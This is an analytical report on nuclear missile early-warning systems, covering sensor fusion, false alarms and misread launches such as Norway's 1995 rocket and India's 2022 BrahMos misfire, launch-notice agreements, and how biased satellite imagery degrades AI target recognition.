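Reducing all the sensor readings to one number is dangerous because an officer who receives only that number can't tell whether the sensors agree. A reported 99 per cent chance of attack could come from a satellite and a radar that each detected a missile, or from a satellite that detected something extremely bright while the radar detected nothing. The program must also account for how far the sensors share errors. In the illustration, a program that wrongly treated those errors as independent would report a 99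 per cent chance of attack when the correct figure was 2 per cent.

Disagreement between displays can help reveal a fault. Forden notes that in June 1980 the command posts did not always show the same number of missiles. A single merged display would have hidden that discrepancy without fixing the fault.

Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a warning system should display what it measured. In 1983, the system would have displayed "flash" instead of "launch" or "missile strike". The operator would have to interpret more, which takes time, but would be less likely to mistake the computer's conclusion for an observation. When a system combines infrared and radar data, designers could also show each sensor's result next to the combined result.

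### China's warning system

China now has the sensors for a two-sensor rule. In December 2025 the Pentagon assessed that China had infrared satellites and several large radars that could detect incoming intercontinental missiles, and that these would let it strike back before the first warheads exploded. American analysts call this an early warning counterstrike posture.

Richter and Tom argue in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Jamestown Foundation, April 2026) that China probably does not have the rule itself. They point to Chinese military research on fusing sensor data to identify missiles faster, including a study by people linked to a missile test complex in Xinjiang. They also find that Chinese analysts are optimistic that AI can separate real alarms from false ones without slowing the response. Richter and Tom warn that officers with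 only minutes to respond may act on a high-confidence result from the fused data without checking whether two different kinds of sensor agree.

Chinese researchers take false alarms seriously. A writer in the army's official newspaper cited the alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation. Researchers at the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites, and others have proposed combining several scans to check whether an object keeps appearing where its course predicts. This should remove random noise, which rarely follows a course. It would be less effective against a reflection that persists across scans, because repeated scans by one sensor are not independent.

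China has reasons to set a low threshold. Horowitz and colleagues write that its officials fear their warning system would miss a surprise attack that could destroy their nuclear forces on the ground. They therefore worry more about missing a real attack, while American officials worry more about false alarms. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI, cited by Richter and Tom, found the same emphasis. A country confident that its forces would survive a first strike can wait for better evidence, because it could still retaliate if it missed the attack.

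The evidence on Chinese launch procedures is much weaker. Richter and Tom write in their summary that China "likely lacks" a two-sensor safeguard, but they concede in their conclusion that secrecy makes this difficult to assess with high confidence. They also accept that research on sensor fusion doesn't rule out such a safeguard. A published algorithm reveals little about what officers must check before a launch, and armed forces seldom publish those procedures.

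They would change their assessment if they found separate computer assessments for each type of sensor, more discussion by Chinese leaders of false alarms, or signs that decision-makers treat fused results only as advice. They find little of this in Chinese journals and public debate.

### Whether machine learning would reduce false alarms

Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 specialists in nuclear security and technology for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers. The specialists often mentioned better warning as a possible benefit of AI. A program could compare data from more sensors than a crew can watch and recognise patterns sooner, giving leaders more time to think. Horowitz and colleagues also think automation could reduce false alarms, though they call many of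 the expected gains speculative. Neither work measures error rates with and without AI.

Using machine learning to reduce false alarms could be worthwhile. If it cut them by a factor of ten in the single-sensor illustration without missing more attacks, the crew would see one about every 11 years instead of almost every year. An alarm would then have only about a 9 per cent chance of being real, so the crew would still need a second sensor.

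The main objection is that developers have no real examples to learn from, because no large nuclear attack has ever taken place. This matters less for recognising a rocket, because tests and regional wars supply plenty of real launches, and satellites constantly record reflections and other harmless signals. It matters much more for judging whether a country is about to attack. Horowitz and colleagues write that there is "zero actual data" on reliable signs of an imminent pre-emptive nuclear strike, and that a country preparing to strike first may look much like one preparing to retaliate because it fears being attacked. A program could flag the behaviour as unusual, but it would have no past cases for learning what the behaviour meant.

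Detecting a mass attack falls between these tasks. Each rocket would look familiar, but the program would never have seen hundreds rising at once, perhaps while the enemy attacked the satellites. Shaw and colleagues say developers would need synthetic data, meaning computer-generated examples of events that have never happened. One interviewee urged great care in creating and checking these examples. A simulated attack is based partly on its designers' guesses about how an enemy would behave, and a program that performs well on it may only have learned those guesses.

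For the same reason, a program's false alarm rate is easier to test than its ability to detect attacks. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a program gives fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 hours, engineers could run it for about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, without a false alarm. To show with the same confidence that it detects at least 99 per cent of attacks, they would need it to detect about 300 real attacks in a row. A developer could therefore make a program look better in peacetime by having it dismiss more signals, and nobody could measure directly whether it would also dismiss a real attack.

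Shaw and colleagues suggest having several different AI models vote, so that one model's bias or invented result does not decide the outcome. This would help if the models made different mistakes. But if developers trained them all on the same simulated attacks, the models could share a false assumption. Their agreement would then be little stronger evidence than agreement from the second sensor that repeats half the first one's errors.

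Even an accurate program might not give leaders more time. Scholars disagree about this, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). Some expect earlier and better warning to allow more careful decisions, while others fear that machines will act so quickly that a conflict escalates before people can intervene. The second danger applies mainly if governments also use the faster warning to speed up their response.

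### What models of accidental war estimate

A false alarm leads to war only if it gets past later checks and a leader decides to launch. Several researchers have tried to calculate how often that might happen. After six false alarms at NORAD between 1978 and 1980, Marsh (1985) modelled the warning system in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a master's thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School. Later researchers drew on her work.

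In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) combined NORAD's false-alarm data with a model of the steps from alarm to launch. They concluded that in a major crisis, leaders would have almost no time to distinguish a false alarm from an attack unless they were prepared to launch on warning. They estimated that under that policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur about 50 per cent of the time during a lengthy crisis.

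The 50 per cent figure is not the chance of nuclear war, because the calculation assumes a crisis is already under way and does not estimate how likely one is. A leader who received such an alarm might also decide not to launch.

Barrett and colleagues tried to fill in the missing steps for the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could lead to a launch, and multiplied the rate of false alarms by the chance that each later safeguard would fail. They assumed that in calm periods both countries require signs of an attack from both satellites and radar. In a crisis, they assumed, a launch would require signs from only one kind of sensor, and an alarm that crews cannot explain in time may also reach the leader.

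In the model, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when leaders must decide is e^(−*w*/*y*), where *w* is the number of minutes they have to decide and *y* is the average number of minutes crews take to resolve an alarm. The *Appendix and Supplement* to the article gives 3.5 minutes as the most likely value of *y*. For a Russian leader launching on warning of American land-based missiles, the most likely decision time is 16 minutes, which leaves about a 1 per cent chance that the alarm is unresolved. For missiles from a nearby submarine, the decision time is at most one minute, and the chance is at least 75 per cent.

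The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, which show between 43 and 255 Missile Display Conferences a year and either zero or two Threat Assessment Conferences. These totals are far below the thousands of routine conferences that the Crimson reports, so they probably include only those that crews held because of a possible threat. Barrett and colleagues put the most likely chance of a US-Russian crisis at 2 per cent a year and assumed that one would last 13 to 30 days. They then ran the model 10,000 times with different values. A preprint from June 2013 gives these estimates of the chance of an inadvertent launch by either country in a year:

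| | If a launch is possible at any time | If a launch is possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90 per cent range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |

Under these inputs, crises take up about half a day a year on average, yet they account for about half of the mean risk in the first column.

The ranges are wide because nobody knows how a leader would respond. Barrett and colleagues found no past case of a false attack warning reaching a leader during a crisis, so they treated every launch probability from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, which gives an average of 50 per cent. For calm periods they had one case, a Norwegian research rocket in 1995 that did not lead to a launch, and with that case their formula gives an average of about 33 per cent. If Soviet leaders would have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating, as Podvig (2025)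 argues, both averages are much too high for the Soviet side.

Other assumptions are doubtful. The model treats Russia's warning system as equivalent to America's and uses alarm rates that were already 30 years old. Barrett and colleagues say they probably overestimated some inputs, including the chance of a crisis, but may have underestimated the total risk because they left out many ways the system could fail. They advise readers to give more weight to the ranges and overall trends than to any single number. Their check against history is weak, because 37 years without such a war casts doubt only on estimates above about 8 per cent a year.

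In the model, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the risk, because the formula gives the next alarm a higher chance of reaching the leader when officers have rejected fewer past alarms. This effect comes partly from the statistical method, but real crews might also take an alarm more seriously if they had rarely seen a false one.

The model is more useful for comparing safeguards. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had done so, the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If both lowered the alert level of their forces half the time, it would fall to 0.5 per cent. Guesses about how leaders would behave affect this comparison less than they affect the annual figures, because the same guesses are used in the estimates with and without each safeguard.

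## When a missile test or research rocket looks like an attack

When someone fires a research rocket or a test missile, infrared and radar sensors both correctly report a launch, so a second sensor cannot expose a false alarm. Any mistake is about the rocket's payload or purpose, which no warning sensor measures.

### What sensors can measure in the first minutes

| Measurement | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
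|---|---|---|
| Launch site | The country or sea area the missile came from, and whether a known test range is there | Who fired it, if it came from a submarine, and whether the launch was authorised |
| Number of missiles | Whether the launch is large enough to destroy many targets | Whether a single missile is a test, an accident or the first shot of a larger attack |
| Direction | Which regions lie along the flight path | Where along that path the missile will come down |
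| Speed when the engines stop | Roughly how far the missile could travel | Its target, because a fast missile on a steep path can land close to its launch site |
| Predicted impact point | Where a warhead will land if it only coasts | Whether the warhead is nuclear, conventional or a dummy |

The predicted impact point is the most useful of these, but it takes time to become reliable. If air resistance and the Earth's rotation are ignored, a missile whose engines stop at 7.2 km a second can fly about 10,000 km, and one whose engines stop at 7.3 km a second can fly over 600 km further. A missile accelerating at five times gravity gains that extra speed in about two seconds, so a prediction made while the engines are burning can be wrong by hundreds of kilometres. Cruise missiles and gliding warheads can keep steering, so predictions for them can be wrong until the last moments.

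A missile's speed shows how far it could fly, which is easy to confuse with where it is going. On 31 October 2024 North Korea fired an intercontinental missile almost straight up. Japan's defence ministry said it rose more than 7,000 km, flew for 86 minutes and landed only about 1,000 km away. A missile that fast could have reached the United States on a flatter path.

Warning crews report what they can measure. Under the instructions Hayes quotes, crews in the American regional warning system use the first voice report to state whether there was one launch or several, name the nearest country and, where the regional command wants it, list the areas at risk. The report has no entry for payload or purpose. Russian alarms also sort launches by number, with labels such as "a single target" and "a massive launch", according to Podvig. Strategic Command defines a missile threat as any missile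 event that could threaten North America, US forces or allies, among others, so an operator can correctly apply that label to a missile with a dummy warhead.

### The Norwegian research rocket of 1995

At about 7:24 a.m. local time on 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. The four-stage rocket flew towards the North Pole and reached a height of about 1,500 km, which brought it into view of the Russian warning radar near Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula.

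Forden and colleagues explain why the radar could have mistaken the research rocket for a Trident, the missile that American submarines carry. The rocket dropped its first two stages too low for the radar to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar's horizon, but momentum carried it into view, where it trailed the rest of the rocket much as a Trident's discarded first stage would. The fourth stage then climbed at about the same speed and height as a Trident burning its second stage, and the rocket threw off its nosecone at a similar point. Forden and colleagues think the radar's computers were almost certainly programmed to raise an alarm at this sequence, but they infer this from the physics because Russia has never released the official details.

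The rocket was flying away from Russia, which was evidence against an attack, although it was fast enough to reach Moscow. Norway expected the last stage to land in the Arctic Ocean, about 1,800 km to the north, and Moscow is a similar distance from Andøya, at about 1,850 km.

The rocket's course did fit one kind of attack, however. It crossed the path that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A Trident missile there could have released several warheads to explode high above the Earth and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. The Russian military was studying this possibility at the time, according to a newspaper account in Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020).

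Russia could check part of that theory with its satellites, which had a full view of the American land-based missile fields and detected no launches. They could not watch the oceans where the Trident submarines patrolled. A blinding strike makes little sense unless other missiles follow it. Forden and colleagues think this is why the lack of launches led Russian leaders to conclude that the rocket was probably not the start of an attack. Later reports said they tracked the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

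Norway had announced the launch in a letter that its foreign ministry sent to embassies in Oslo on 21 December 1994. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), which Podvig runs, published the letter. The ministry announced three rockets, including one four-stage Black Brant XII, and asked the embassies to inform their governments. The rockets could fly between 5 a.m. and noon on any of the 27 days from 15 January to 10 February, a total of 189 hours.

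Most of the letter listed the areas where ships should watch for falling stages. The area for the Black Brant's last stage extended about 600 km north and south of the predicted point. The ministry didn't give the rocket's height or speed, or warn that it might resemble a missile. It ended the request with "No reply to this note is necessary", so it had no routine way to learn whether the notice had reached a radar crew.

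Podvig now thinks that the radar operators, and perhaps the early-warning command centre, most likely never received the notification letter. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022) also describes the crew at Olenegorsk as unaware of the launch. In 2005 Podvig suggested that Russian officials might have registered the letter but not noticed how large the rocket was. Andøya had already launched more than 600 rockets, all smaller, so the crew may have expected another small one. Forwarding the letter could fix the first problem, but fixing the second would take someone who knew what the rocket would look like on radar. Norway changed its notification procedures after the incident.

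### The dispute over the nuclear briefcase

On the day of the launch, the Russian news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no missile defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later. The story shocked Norwegian officials, according to the Oslo Nuclear Project, which draws on Norwegian archives. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, to confer with the defence minister and generals while they tracked the rocket.

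Writers disagree widely about how dangerous this was. Peter Vincent Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Joseph Cirincione, an American arms control specialist, wrote that he believed military officials had told Yeltsin he had to launch. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the warning system automatically activated Yeltsin's briefcase, but that the alert was over in minutes and reportedly never reached the missile crews. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm was very unlikely to have reached Yeltsin, and rated the danger at "3 out of 10".

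The evidence for the more frightening versions is weak. They rely heavily on Yeltsin's word, and he had reasons to exaggerate. The war in Chechnya had damaged Russia's image as a military power, and the newspaper Kommersant suggested at the time that he wanted to remind the West of its nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system also stood to gain, because they were resisting a takeover by the missile forces. Podvig found no disinterested source who knew the system well and could confirm that anyone activated the briefcases that day. He cites some evidence that officers demonstrated one to Yeltsin the next day.

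Podvig's own case depends partly on private conversations, and in 2000 he co-wrote the article by Forden and colleagues, which treated Yeltsin's involvement as fact. Not all Russian sources agree with him. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a defence ministry research institute, saw no danger, "none at all". But in 2014 the armed forces' newspaper, Krasnaya Zvezda, wrote that the launch had put the world at risk of a nuclear exchange.

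Podvig's argument about procedure is stronger. Even if Yeltsin conferred with his generals, standard procedure allowed them to issue at most a preliminary command, as it had in 1983. There is no report that they did. Podvig adds that Soviet leaders might not have retaliated against a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, because they would have presumed it was an accident.

The Russian military insisted that the incident showed its system working as intended, according to PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*. The alarm did stop in time, but this was one rocket in a fairly calm year, and Russian satellites showed that the American missile fields were quiet. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform in a crisis.

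Russia's published doctrine has also changed since then. The 2020 version reserves the right to use nuclear weapons on receiving "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks that Russia may have written these passages mainly to make an attacker less certain, and that its basic procedures have probably not changed. If he is wrong, leaders might no longer wait for explosions on Russian soil before responding, and a misread rocket would be more dangerous than it was in 1995.

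### The Ramstein alert of December 2020

In December 2020 the command post at Ramstein, an American air base in Germany, warned personnel of a possible incoming missile. It later said an alert system had reported "a real-world missile launch in the European theater", and the launch was then judged to be part of a training exercise and no threat to the area. The War Zone's *Ramstein Air Base In Germany Experiences Potential Incoming Missile Scare* reproduces the message.

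The disarmament group Global Zero attributes the alarm to a planned Russian exercise. This is plausible, because on the same day a Russian submarine in the Far East fired four ballistic missiles at a target area in Arkhangelsk, in northwestern Russia. A satellite could have detected the launches, and the missiles were flying towards Europe.

But the base didn't name Russia or mention a submarine. It placed the launch in the European theatre, while the submarine fired from the other side of Asia. The War Zone reported the Russian test as a notable coincidence and said it did not know whether that test, another launch or even an allied drill had caused the alert. Without a launch time from the American side, the link to the submarine remains a reasonable guess.

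The alert followed the regional policy of warning people first and working out the details afterwards. American commanders usually know about foreign missile exercises in advance, from official declarations or intelligence, so these launches don't set off alarms. The War Zone called it quite possible that they had no such information this time, or nothing definite. The article also notes that newer infrared satellites can detect artillery fire, aircraft crashes and cruise missile launches as well, so crews have more real events to identify.

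### India's accidental launch into Pakistan

On 9 March 2022 India fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan by mistake. It took off from Sirsa, in the Indian state of Haryana, and came down about 200 km away near Mian Channu, in Pakistan's Punjab province, according to Janes' *Technical fault causes Indian missile to crash in Pakistan*. At nearly three times the speed of sound, a flight of that length takes about four minutes.

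Kimball writes in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* that the missile was unarmed and hit neither civilians nor a military target, and that Pakistan did not fire back. Pakistani radar could not have shown that the missile was unarmed. A Pakistani official quoted in DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) described the BrahMos as nuclear-capable. The launch site, direction and border crossing were consistent with an attack. The main evidence against one was that India fired a single missile and nothing followed it.

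India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after it happened, and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance. Kadidal (2022) reports that in August an air force inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed them. In March 2024 the air force told the Delhi High Court that the missile's combat connectors had remained attached to a junction box, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. These explanations are compatible, because leaving a connector attached is a human error that can trigger a launch electrically.

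Not everyone accepts them. Kazmi, writing for a Pakistani think tank, rules out an accident and argues that India most likely targeted Pakistan deliberately. She stresses that the air force has struggled to give a satisfactory explanation and that one of the dismissed officers is suing, saying it blamed him unfairly. But the Indian government's statements in that case suggest an accident. According to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*, the government told the court that the misfire had embarrassed the country and could have led to a warlike situation. An accident is more likely, but the two sides still disagree about intent long after they had the wreckage, the witnesses and a court case to study. An officer who had to judge intent from a radar track in four minutes would have had much less evidence.

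### Launch notices as data

The 2011 instructions that Hayes describes show how a warning system uses advance notice. They put planned American and Canadian launches in a separate category of "domestic" missile events, along with scheduled foreign launches from American or Canadian test ranges. They then sort domestic and "cooperative" launches into three types:

- Type 1 launches will probably be visible to the sensors and could become reportable events.
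- Type 2 launches will probably be visible too, but cannot become reportable.
- Type 3 launches are research rockets, which the sensors might detect but are not expected to.

These labels depend on information that the sensors don't provide. A satellite measures the same heat whether or not a launch is scheduled. The third type also shows how a rocket like the Black Brant can surprise a crew. Most research rockets are small and stay low, so people who handle the notices may get used to ignoring them.

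Three agreements set out when countries should warn one another of launches. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first in 1988, and Russia took over the Soviet obligations. The Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment from 2002, has more than 140 member countries. India and Pakistan signed their own in 2005.

| Agreement | What countries must announce | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
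| US-Soviet, 1988 | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, at least 24 hours ahead, with the date, launch area and impact area | Shorter-range land-based missiles, cruise missiles and research rockets |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, with the general class, time window, launch area and direction | Cruise missiles, a minimum notice period, and countries outside it, such as China, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea |
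| India-Pakistan, 2005 | Flight tests of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles, at least three days before a five-day window opens | Cruise missiles and accidental launches |

The India-Pakistan agreement also requires test sites to be at least 40 km from the border and planned impact areas to be at least 70 km from it. A ballistic missile launched from close to the border would therefore clearly not be an agreed test. The agreement did not cover the BrahMos launch, both because the BrahMos is a cruise missile and because the launch was an accident.

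None of the three agreements lets the receiving country inspect the payload before launch. A notice states where and roughly when a missile will fly, but the recipient has to trust the sender that the launch is a test.

### Recent practice

On 25 September 2024 China fired an intercontinental missile with a dummy warhead from Hainan into the South Pacific, its first such test over the open ocean since 1980. China said it had informed the countries concerned. The Pentagon confirmed that it had received advance notice, which it welcomed. Japan's government said it had received no notice of a missile test, only a navigation warning about falling space debris. The launch could therefore have surprised Japan's warning crews, even though those of its ally, the United States, had been told of the test.

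Russia gave much shorter notice on 21 November 2024, when it struck the Ukrainian city of Dnipro with a new ballistic missile called Oreshnik. The Kremlin said it had sent the United States an automatic warning 30 minutes before the launch, through the centres that handle nuclear risk messages. It added that it had no duty to do so, because the missile had an intermediate range. The Pentagon confirmed it had received notice shortly beforehand. Ukraine's air force at first identified the weapon as an intercontinental missile.

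The Oreshnik can carry nuclear warheads, but this one did not. Sensors could detect that Russia had launched a large ballistic missile at Ukraine, and its course would have shown Americans that it was not heading towards them. But sensors could not show that the warheads were non-nuclear until they landed. The launch was a real but non-nuclear attack, so a system that sorts every launch into "test" or "nuclear attack" would have misclassified it.

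North Korea does not announce its ballistic missile tests to its neighbours, so the lack of a notice gives Japanese crews almost no evidence about whether a North Korean missile launch is a test or an attack. North Korea has sometimes warned Japan about satellite launches, including one in May 2024, when the rocket exploded in flight.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The 1988 agreement on launch notices is separate and did not expire with it. When Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, it said it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement. The two governments do not routinely publish these notices, so outsiders can't easily check how complete or punctual they are. New START's expiry removed the treaty's legal basis for inspections and data exchanges, which had helped each country learn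 where the other's missiles were and what they normally looked like.

### When a notice is missing, late or false

Software can compare a launch with the notices on file and show the operator which details match. Norway's letter about its 1995 launch gave the launcher's coordinates, a time window and the predicted impact points. If someone had entered these in the warning computer, it could have shown within minutes that the track was consistent with the announced rocket.

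A missing notice is harder to interpret. Suppose attackers never announce their launches, and let *r* be the share of harmless launches for which a notice reaches the crew. The absence of a notice is then 1/(1 − *r*) times as probable in an attack as in a harmless launch. A missing notice therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 20 if *r* is 95 per cent, but only by 2 if *r* is 50 per cent. A program that uses 95 per cent when the true share is 50 per cent will overstate the odds of an attack tenfold.

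The share *r* has to count only notices that reach the radar station, since they can get lost on the way from the foreign ministry. Norway did send its letter, so counting notices sent would have made the system look reliable. Software should also keep a separate figure for each country and type of launch. For North Korean missile tests, *r* is close to zero, so a missing notice barely changes the odds that a launch is an attack.

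A country could also announce a test to disguise an attack. Suppose it would do this in one attack out of ten, while crews receive notices for 95 per cent of harmless launches. A matching notice then divides the odds of an attack by about 9.5, but doesn't rule one out. A program that automatically hides announced launches would treat the notice as proof that the launch is harmless. It would be safer to keep displaying the track, mark it as matching a notice, and remove the mark if a second missile appears or the first leaves the announced course. Broad notices deserve less weight, because an attack could more easily match one by chance or design. A notice covering 189 hours and an impact area hundreds of kilometres wide excludes far fewer launches than one covering a single hour and a narrow corridor.

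Warning software needs to be able to revise its first assessment, because notice of a test or research launch may arrive late. American regional crews already revise their reports by hand. Hayes quotes instructions that they must update a report when new information arrives, and that the Missile Warning Center should give users a "worst case" in the meantime. Assuming the worst case by default would be dangerous in nuclear warning. A notice that arrives only after the launch also needs careful checking, since an attacker could send one to delay a response. The display should show when the notice arrived and whether it came through an authenticated channel.

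A country cannot give advance notice of an accidental launch like the one in March 2022. It can only call once it discovers the mistake, and a four-minute flight may end before anyone calls. The call would still matter, because the other side may take much longer than four minutes to decide how to respond.

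## How skewed and missing satellite imagery misleads target recognition

Target recognition software learns from satellite and drone images in which people have labelled the objects. The images are biased if they systematically misrepresent the places where an armed force uses the software. Random errors tend to cancel out as developers add images, but bias remains if the new images have the same gaps as the old ones.

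### Where the bias comes from

Satellites have photographed some places and seasons far more than others. *GeoMeld* (2026), a project to build a more balanced collection from about 2.5 million locations, found that existing archives contain disproportionately many images of North America and Europe. *EarthView* (2025) gives some of the reasons. The European Sentinel-2 satellites cover the whole Earth every five days, but each pixel is at least 10 metres wide. Commercial companies such as Maxar (now Vantor) offer pixels as small as 0.3 metres, but only on demand, less often and at a higher price. Detailed images therefore accumulate where customers pay for them. Cloudy seasons also leave some countries with fewer usable pictures. *EarthView* expects such biases to do much less harm than those in language models, but that comparison is less reassuring for software that helps choose targets.

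Viewing conditions also introduce bias. A truck 12 metres long and 3 metres wide fills about 400 pixels in an image with 0.3-metre pixels, but only about a third of a pixel in one with 10-metre pixels. The camera's angle changes an object's outline and shadow, snow hides edges, and cloud can hide the whole object. Radar satellites work through cloud and darkness, but their images record reflected radio pulses, so a program trained on photographs needs separate training to interpret them.

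People can also introduce bias when they label the images. A labeller may have to decide from a blurred shape whether a vehicle is a missile launcher or a fuel truck. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a set of tests for machine learning under changed conditions, note that labelled satellite data usually cover limited places and periods, because someone has to check the site on the ground or an expert has to label the image by hand. If labellers make the same mistake in both the training and test images, the test will mark the program correct for repeating it.

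Finally, companies and governments control who gets current images. A well-trained program can correctly identify everything in a picture and still mislead its users if the picture is a month old.

### Why a program can be confident and wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. It can happen when new images come from a place or period absent from the training data, or when conditions that were rare in the training images become common.

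The program's confidence rating often doesn't reveal the problem. A typical recogniser gives each category a score and converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the only categories are launcher, truck and building. The program must assign a snow-covered hay trailer to one of them. If the trailer's outline resembles a launcher much more than a truck or a building, the program could report "launcher" with 95 per cent confidence. That figure only compares the three categories with one another, and doesn't measure whether the training images contained anything like a hay trailer in snow.

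In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson said an experimental US Air Force targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but rated its own confidence at 90 per cent, according to Military Times. He blamed the training data. An officer who trusted the rating would have expected 10 errors in every 100 identifications, when the true number was about 75. The rating implied odds of 9 to 1 that an identification was right, about 27 times the actual odds of 1 to 3. Sensor fusion software that used the rating would carry this exaggeration into its combined result.

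One remedy is to have the program pass images to a person whenever its confidence is low. This works only if the program is more likely to be wrong when its confidence is low, and the Air Force program was very confident when it was wrong. In a discussion of software that screens online comments, Koh and colleagues also cite research that found that letting a program abstain can make its results worse for groups that are rare in the training data.

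### How an average hides the problem

The numbers in this example do not describe any real system. Suppose a program identifies 90 per cent of objects correctly in clear scenes but only 30 per cent in snow. Its overall accuracy depends on how common snow is:

*overall accuracy = (share of clear scenes × 90%) + (share of snowy scenes × 30%)*

If 5 per cent of the test images show snow, the program identifies 87 per cent of objects correctly. In a winter campaign where 70 per cent of the scenes are snowy, the same program identifies 48 per cent correctly, so its errors rise from 13 to 52 per 100 objects.

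The test average can also lead developers to choose the wrong improvement, such as raising accuracy in clear scenes from 90 to 92 per cent when they could instead raise accuracy in snow from 30 to 60 per cent.

| Version of the program | Score on the test (5% snow) | Score in the campaign (70% snow) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 48% |
| Slightly better in clear scenes | 88.9% | 48.6% |
| Much better in snow | 88.5% | 69% |

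A buyer who compared only the overall test scores would choose the version that is better in clear scenes, even though it would do far worse in the campaign. Separate scores for snow, cloud, forest and desert would prevent this mistake if each condition had enough test images.

### What experiments on satellite images found

Koh and colleagues measured the effects of place and time in a test called FMoW-WILDS. The test uses high-resolution satellite images from more than 200 countries, sorted into 62 types of building or land use, such as schools and shopping malls. They trained a program on 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, then tested it at locations outside the training set, with 11,327 images from the same years and 22,108 from 2016 to 2018.

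Average accuracy was 59.7 per cent on the older test images and 53.0 per cent on the newer ones. On images from 2017, the last year in the collection, it was 48.1 per cent. The regional results varied much more:

| Region | Accuracy on images from 2002–2013 | Accuracy on images from 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
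| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |

The program was wrong about two in three African images taken a few years after the training period. A developer who tested each region only on images from the training years would have missed this, because Africa looked like one of the easiest regions in those years.

A shortage of African images can't fully explain this, because Oceania had even fewer and accuracy there held up better. Koh and colleagues suggest that buildings in Oceania look more like those in well-photographed regions, and that Africa may have changed more over the period. The African images also had a different mix of categories, with far more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities. Koh and colleagues found no sharp drop in accuracy linked to a new type of satellite that came into service in 2014.

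On this task, at least, using newer training images improved accuracy more than changing the training method. When the researchers drew half of the training images from 2013 to 2018, without increasing the total, average accuracy on the newer test images rose from 53.0 to 57.4 per cent. In the worst region it rose from 32.3 to 48.6 per cent. Three training methods designed to cope with differences between training and test images did no better than ordinary training.

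These results are several years old and the categories are civilian, so they can't give an error rate for a military system in 2026. Researchers still use the collection. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares countries instead of continents, arguing that continents vary too much within them to be useful units. It uses the 25 countries or regions with the most training images, which gives enough data for each but leaves out the countries with the fewest images, where a program may do worst.

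Many developers now start with a foundation model, a large model trained on a huge archive, and adapt it to a particular task. *GeoBS* (2025) found less geographic bias in such models than in programs built for a single task. However, it also compared two foundation models for satellite images and found that the adapted version of CROMA was almost always more accurate than SatMAE but had much stronger geographic bias. A buyer who compared only average accuracy would therefore have chosen the model whose accuracy varied more from place to place.

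Other experiments damage clear images on purpose. *Visual Instruction Pretraining for Domain-Specific Foundation Models* (2025) took 12 types of damage from *REOBench* (2025), a set of robustness tests, and applied them to DIOR-R, a collection of overhead images with labelled objects. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a program finds and locates objects with few false detections. The new model averaged 69.00 on the damaged images, 4.37 below its score on clean images, which was the smallest drop. Without a training step designed to make it more robust, it averaged 67.13 and dropped by 4.78.

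That drop is not directly comparable with the larger fall in Africa, because the damaged images still show the same places and objects as the clean ones, so the program does not have to recognise unfamiliar buildings. Koh and colleagues warn that a program that copes with artificial damage may still fail when real conditions change. They cite a method that made programs more robust on ordinary photographs but consistently less robust on satellite images.

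An average can also hide which details are lost. *ROSE-SAM3* (November 2026) tests programs that outline whatever a user names. Under noise or fog, such a program may still find the right general class but lose the fine structure needed to separate neighbouring areas. A targeting system could then find a vehicle but be unable to determine whether it is a launcher.

### What is known about Maven's accuracy

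The best-known public figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. As Military Times summarises them, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its error rate was therefore about two and a half times theirs. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

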